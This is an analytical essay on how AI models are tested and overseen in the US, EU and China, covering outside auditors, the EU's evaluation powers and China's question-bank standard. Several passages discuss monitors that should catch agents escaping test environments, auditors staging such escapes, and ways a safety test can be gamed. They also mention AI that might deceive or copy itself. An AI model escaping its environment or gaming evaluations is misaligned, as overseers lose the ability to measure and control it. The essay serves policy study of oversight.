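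The Federation of American Scientists also argues that the NSA's two roles weaken the framework's credibility, because an agency that both sets a standard and applies it has nobody outside to catch its errors. The NSA also has its own interest in the models it assesses, because it spies on foreign computer networks and could use a model that is good at hacking. The order provides for limits on how the government may use the models it receives, but those limits aren't public.

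Protect Democracy's lawyer argues that criteria known only to a few powerful officials and companies invite corruption. There is no public evidence of corruption here. But early access to a model is commercially valuable, and the government helps choose who gets it, so the selection of partners should be more open than the test.

### Proposed remedies

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres as outside assessors. These are non-profit laboratories that work mainly for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a security centre run by MITRE. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The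 proposal follows the model of FedRAMP, under which the government approves cloud services after an outside assessment.

This is a good proposal because it would let more experts check the benchmark without making it public. However, the centres would be less independent of the government than of the companies, because they rely on defence contracts and already work with the agencies that run the benchmark. According to the paper, the extra time needed for another assessor would be manageable, but a second review of every model could use up much of a 30-day window. The centres could avoid this delay by checking the tasks, the scoring and the threshold before any model arrives, and again whenever the NSA changes them.

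The paper also recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and CISA. The criteria would depend on an organisation's function, for example whether it runs a power grid or maintains software that many hospitals use. I can't see a good security argument against publishing them. They reveal nothing about the test, and a small utility needs to know how to qualify.

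Congress could require testing. The Congressional Research Service mentions a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act (H.R. 6356), that would require evaluations of certain AI models before deployment. It also mentions a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would set out frameworks for transparency, assessment and security testing. Either could mean that fewer developers stay out of testing. But requiring tests wouldn't by itself let an outsider check the NSA's threshold. Congress would have to provide for that separately.

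### What the private auditors would examine

Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose AI business is part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

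- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should also keep models from breaking into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

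An audit of controls differs from a benchmark. Suppose a company has a monitor that should raise an alarm when an agent leaves its test environment. A benchmark would measure how often the agent escapes, while an auditor might stage 50 escapes and count the alarms. Even if the monitor caught all 50, its true miss rate could be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence, and a real agent might escape in a way the auditor hadn't thought of. Still, such an audit could have exposed the lack of live monitoring at UK AISI before its incident in July 2026.

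The accord had no dates. On 3 December, the companies met the administration's AI task force, and the White House published the dates they had agreed. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for its technical controls |
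| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls, and try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord |

Under these dates, a company could hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards to audit against. The board committee could then review compliance after the auditor has had only a few weeks to work, and Stan notes that auditors have no deadline for finishing. The first board reviews may therefore rely mostly on information from the company's own staff.

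The auditor's job is also less clear than it was in September. According to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company will set up an internal team and "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". Under the accord, the auditor was to assess the controls that monitor the models, so an auditor who also did the monitoring would be assessing their own work.

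### Who sets the auditors' standards?

So far, the companies set the standards that auditors check. They agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and each must adopt minimum standards for its own controls. A standard that requires a company to "have a monitor" is much easier to meet than one that requires the monitor to catch 95% of staged escapes. An honest auditor could approve one company under the first standard and another under the second, and a reader who saw only the approvals would think their controls were equally good.

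Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an audit, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm might assess controls it helped design, or accept a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent checks on audit quality. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, adds that rules would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones.

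Both auditors would profit from rules that favour established firms, and Desai's company sells AI audits. But their criticism is sound, and METR's experience supports it. METR takes no money from AI companies and still had to negotiate what it could see and publish. An auditor paid by the company would have less bargaining power and more reason to be lenient.

Few people have all the skills for the job. Technical evaluators understand how models behave, while traditional auditors know how to check whether an organisation follows its own procedures. Desai points to a new service that combines a standard security audit with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. Regular retesting makes sense when a company may release several models in a year, though the accord doesn't appear to require it.

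The government could settle some of these questions. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Cairncross run its working group on the accord. Another of its leaders, Emil Michael, is building a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches and jailbreaks.

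Officials discussed no new laws or rules at the first meeting. The accord does not rule out turning its commitments into law later, but Trump has called it "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) describes the terms similarly in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The audits may also go unread outside the companies. The auditors report to the board committee, and the companies have not clearly committed to sending the reports to the government or publishing them. Publishing them in full would be unwise, because a list of ways to get past a monitor would help attackers and perhaps future models. But each company could publish the auditor's name and fee, along with the audit's scope, standard and overall conclusion. The working group could ask for this before the board committees meet in January.

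## Tests under law in the European Union and China

The American and British schemes are voluntary, but the European Union and China have put testing into law. In the EU, the European Commission can demand access to a model and choose which tests to run. In China, companies have to assess many of their public AI services, and a national standard specifies the risks to test for and the pass mark.

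### The Commission's power to evaluate a model

Among general-purpose models, the EU's AI Act sets the strictest rules for those with "systemic risk". This is the risk that the most advanced abilities could cause significant harm across the EU, for instance to public health or safety. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its provider (the company that supplies the model) is complying with the Act, but only if the information the office has already gathered is insufficient. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from its scientific panel. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change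 this power. The European Commission's *Article 92* page, which marks the amendment's changes, shows none to this article.

The Commission may request access to a model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. The request must include the reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusing. Before the request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its own tests and safeguards, which could make an evaluation unnecessary.

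The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, lets the Commission ask for the weights, the computers that run the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test. The Commission can also ask for every level of access that the company gives its own employees. It can make the company switch off logging, which UK AISI has to negotiate.

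These rules mostly address the concern that a company forced to cooperate would hand over little more than the model. However, they contain nothing about help from the company's engineers, which was a strength of the voluntary tests in 2025.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work. It has to consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether they have had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. The company can object to an expert it thinks is unsuitable. These criteria could reduce the already small number of available evaluators, because the Commission may consider an evaluator less independent in September if a developer hired it in March. The Commission only has to consider such contracts, though, so it could still accept an evaluator who signed a confidentiality agreement but took no fee.

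An evaluation can lead the Commission to keep a model off the market. The Commission can do this before opening formal proceedings if it finds an apparent breach of the Act and there is an urgent risk of serious damage. CAISI and UK AISI have no comparable power. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

The Commission's enforcement powers under the AI Act began on 2 August 2026, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It is therefore too early to judge how well the powers work.

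### The scientific panel

The European Commission announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve two-year terms. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must include the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate, but it doesn't have to.

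artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that an alert needs a simple majority. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a company, if at least a third of the members agree, but the AI Office can refuse. Without the office's help, the panel has to rely on what its members can find out for themselves, such as published tests and incident reports. Even so, it gives independent researchers a formal way to prompt a compulsory evaluation, which their counterparts in Britain and the United States lack.

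The Commission can appoint panel members to evaluate a model, without a call for applications. This is quick, but members who have just issued an alert that the model is dangerous may find it hard to conclude that it isn't. The Commission could avoid this problem by choosing members who didn't work on the alert.

### Confidentiality under Article 78

Everyone who helps apply the AI Act must keep what they learn confidential. *Article 78* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists intellectual property and trade secrets, including source code, among the things they must protect. The European Commission's *Recital 167* adds national security, classified information and the integrity of legal proceedings. According to Springlex's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, the authorities must also secure the data they receive and delete what they no longer need. The same duties apply to outside experts.

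The duty to delete data may make results harder to reproduce. If the AI Office deletes its transcripts after closing a case, nobody can later check whether a broken tool caused a low score. The office could reduce this risk by letting a second team review the transcripts before closing the case.

The Commission can share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if the two sides have an agreement that protects it, according to a reproduction of *Article 78*. UK AISI is not a regulator, so it is unclear whether it could receive findings this way.

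An analysis on the blog of the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2025) argues that Article 78 looks balanced but gives trade secrecy too much weight in practice. It proposes giving regulators access on confidential but enforceable terms. The implementing regulation, which came a year later, does much of this. A company can't withhold its weights or code from an evaluation just because they are valuable. In proceedings over a fine, the Commission can make a company justify each claim of confidentiality, and can disclose the material anyway if there is an overriding interest.

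Secrecy is now a bigger problem for the public than for the Commission. Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation requires the Commission to publish the results of an evaluation. The Commission could publish the method, the model version and its overall conclusion without revealing trade secrets.

### When a company has to bring in outside evaluators

Companies will do much of the testing themselves. The EU's 2025 Code of Practice describes one way for them to meet their duties under the Act. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must comply with the Act in some other way. The Code's Safety and Security chapter, reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies only to models with systemic risk. It names four systemic risks that companies must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks;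 and harmful manipulation.

Signatories commit to having independent external evaluators test a model in addition to their own staff. The evaluators can't depend on the company for money, operations or management, and must be free to reach their own conclusions. They also need expertise in the relevant risk, experience in testing models and good information security. In return, the company gives them:

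- the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and where appropriate its internal activations, raw outputs and chain of thought
- information such as the system prompt, relevant training data and earlier test results
- enough computing power, and engineering support to find bugs and refusals that make the model look weaker than it is
- enough time, for which the chapter gives at least 20 business days as appropriate in most cases

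The company also needs the evaluators' permission to store or analyse their questions or the model's answers. Twenty business days, or about four weeks, is close to the 30 days in the American cyber framework, but the European figure is a rough minimum and the American one is a maximum.

There are two exceptions. First, a company doesn't need outside evaluators if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks are acceptable. To qualify, the new model can't raise any materially different risk scenario or have any known difference that would materially increase the risk. It also can't score higher than the reference model on any relevant benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error or a minor gain that doesn't materially increase the risk.

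This exception mainly helps companies releasing smaller or cheaper models, because a new frontier model will usually beat its predecessor on at least one relevant benchmark. The exception depends heavily on the quality of the benchmarks. A company using a benchmark with only 200 questions, for example, could easily miss a real gain of 5 points. Under the chapter, signatories are to allow a wide safety margin for such uncertainty, which should mean bringing in outside evaluators when the result is unclear.

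The reference model may also never have gone through the chapter's full risk assessment. It can be any model that was on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025, as long as the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

The other exception applies if a company looks for qualified evaluators and can't find any. The search has to start early, and the chapter's example is a public call open for 20 business days. With another 20 for the tests, a company would need to begin about eight weeks before release. If the search fails, the company has to account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable, but the chapter doesn't specify how much weight to give it. A company could therefore offer poor terms, get no applicants and release the model anyway. The AI Office should ask to see the terms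 whenever a company uses this exception.

### China's standard and its forerunner

Article 17 of China's 2023 Interim Measures requires a security assessment for generative AI services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. SAC/TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), known as TC260-003, explained how to do the assessment. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes it as a clear yardstick for the assessment. Companies submit the assessment report when they file a service with the authorities.

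The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) followed as a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, and took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" in its number marks it as a recommended standard, so its practical force comes mainly from its role in filing. Its drafters included companies it applies to, such as Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, as well as universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

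Both documents list the same 31 risks in five groups, and both set a minimum number of test questions for each risk:

| Group | Risks | Questions per risk | Questions in group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion, terrorism or ethnic hatred | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination, for instance by ethnicity, gender or age | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as revealing trade secrets | 5 | 20 | 100 |
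| Violations of people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 31 | | 1,130 |

The whole bank needs at least 2,000 questions, so the company can decide how to distribute the other 870. It also writes two smaller banks, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The company should update the main bank and the bank of questions to refuse at least once a month. In the 2025 version, the tests work like this:

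| Test | Smallest bank | Smallest random sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | 2,000 | 1,000 marked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable in each |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

An acceptable answer contains none of the 31 risks. The three tests work well together, because a service that refused everything would pass the first two and fail the third. The questions a service should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass all three tests by making its model avoid politics.

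Companies also have to check their training data. People inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software checks at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must pass. The 2025 version applies these checks separately to text, images, audio and video. If more than 5% of a source's material is illegal or "unhealthy", the company can't use that source.

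In the 2025 version, the 90% pass mark is in the main requirements, but the sizes of the question banks, the sampling rules and the pass marks for refusals are in an appendix labelled "for reference". A company that uses a different method may therefore be able to claim that it meets the 2025 standard. The 2024 version was stricter, since the sampling rules and all the pass marks were requirements and only the sizes of the banks were recommendations.

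The rules on who carries out the assessment also changed. Under TC260-003, a company could assess itself or hire a third party. An in-house report needed the signatures of the company's legal representative, the person responsible for the safety assessment and the person responsible for its legal part. One person could sign in two of these roles. The 2025 standard has no such clause. It is meant for providers, regulators and third-party assessors, and it calls for companies to repeat in-house assessments after important updates, so self-assessment continues.

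### Passing by luck

Suppose 900 of 1,000 sampled answers are acceptable. The standard error is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095

and the 95% margin is about 1.9 percentage points either side. The service has met the pass mark exactly, but its true rate could easily be 89% or 91%.

A service with a true rate of 91% would fail a single check about 12% of the time, and one with a true rate of 89% would pass about 17% of the time. Requiring services to pass both a check by people and a check by software makes weak services less likely to pass by luck. If the two samples are independent and the marking is accurate, the 89% service would pass both checks only about 3% of the time, but the 91% service would fail at least one about 23% of the time.

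The 1.9-point margin applies to what NIST calls generalized accuracy. For accuracy on only the 2,000 questions in a bank, the margin falls to about 1.3 points because the sample covers half of them. This assumes that the service answers each question the same way every time.

The refusal tests are less precise because they use only 300 questions. At a refusal rate of 95%, the margin of error is about plus or minus 2.5 percentage points. A service whose true refusal rate is 93% on questions it should refuse would pass about one time in nine.

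A company that assesses itself could also exploit luck by drawing a new sample after each failure, which neither document forbids. With five tries at a single check, the 89% service has about a 60% chance of passing at least once. Regulators could require companies to report every attempt. They could also require about 916 acceptable answers out of 1,000, which would give them roughly 95% confidence that the true rate is above 90%, but more services just above 90% would then fail.

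### What a Chinese pass mark can hide

A model can score 90% overall and still fail every question on a particular risk. If a bank has 2,000 questions and 50 of them concern terrorism and extremism, a model could get all 50 wrong and still average 97.5%, or fail every question on three such risks and average 92.5%. The standard should have a separate pass mark for each risk. A random sample would contain only about 25 questions on each of these risks, too few for a precise score, so it would help to test all 50.

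A company can also raise its score by choosing easy questions. A model that gives acceptable answers to 85% of the 1,130 required questions would fail if it were scored on those alone. If the company fills the other 870 places with questions that the model answers acceptably 99% of the time, the overall score rises to about 91%.

The company may have trained the model on similar questions. The standard suggests improving a model with a bank of questions that tend to produce risky answers, then retesting it. This is a sensible way to make a model safer, but the standard doesn't require the company to keep the assessment questions out of training. Updating the questions monthly helps only if the new ones are really different.

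Companies write their own questions and procedures for judging the answers, so their scores aren't comparable. For example, one service may score 96% on easy questions and another 91% on hard ones. This is a problem of construct validity, because the score partly measures how demanding the company's test was.

The standard also treats political conformity as part of safety. A Chinese assessor might accept the Communist Party talking points that CAISI counted as a fault. The assessor might also reject a factual answer that harms the "national image", one of the listed risks. A pass therefore shows that a service follows China's rules on content, which is only part of what people elsewhere mean by a safe model.

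CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated *Cybersecurity Technology* into English, writes that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete and how quickly they update their models.

### Access or a fixed test

The EU gives its evaluators access and lets them choose the method. This makes sense for frontier models, because good methods change quickly. In 2024, US AISI stopped an agent after 100 messages, and by 2026 UK AISI was allowing 100 million tokens. If a law had fixed the earlier limit, evaluators following it would now badly underestimate what models can do.

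Leaving the method open also makes the outcome hard to predict. A company can't look up the score at which the Commission would restrict its model, and the Code lets each signatory define its own criteria for acceptable risk. Two companies could therefore get the same test results and make different decisions about release. The Code requires tests to be valid, reproducible and good at drawing out a model's abilities, but leaves a lot to the evaluator's judgement.

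That judgement takes skilled people. In a statement published with artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the chapter's drafting called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They had assumed that the rules would cover only about 5 to 15 providers, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years. Without enough staff, the Commission might be unable to use its right to inspect a company's weights.

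Companies might also release models later in Europe, or not at all, to avoid the rules. This would hurt European users, though a company that stays out of a large market also gives up a lot of revenue.

The Chinese approach is easier to apply to many services. Companies know the pass mark before they start, and small companies can run the tests without specialists in biology or hacking. The standard also checks for excessive refusals, which a regulator concerned only with harm might overlook.

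But a fixed test can miss the most serious risks. TC260-003 told companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself, write malware or help make biological weapons, but it set no test for any of these, and none of them is among the 31 risks. A model that passes the Chinese test could still be able to break into a company's network, because the test examines a service's outputs, not what an agent can do.

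The EU and China could each fix some of the problems with their tests without copying the other's whole system. Before an evaluation, the Commission could write down its method, as UK AISI does, and the results that would lead it to act, then publish both afterwards. China's regulators could keep a bank of 300 questions that companies never see. If a service scored 95% on its company's own questions and 80% on the hidden ones, the gap would be far too large to be due to chance.
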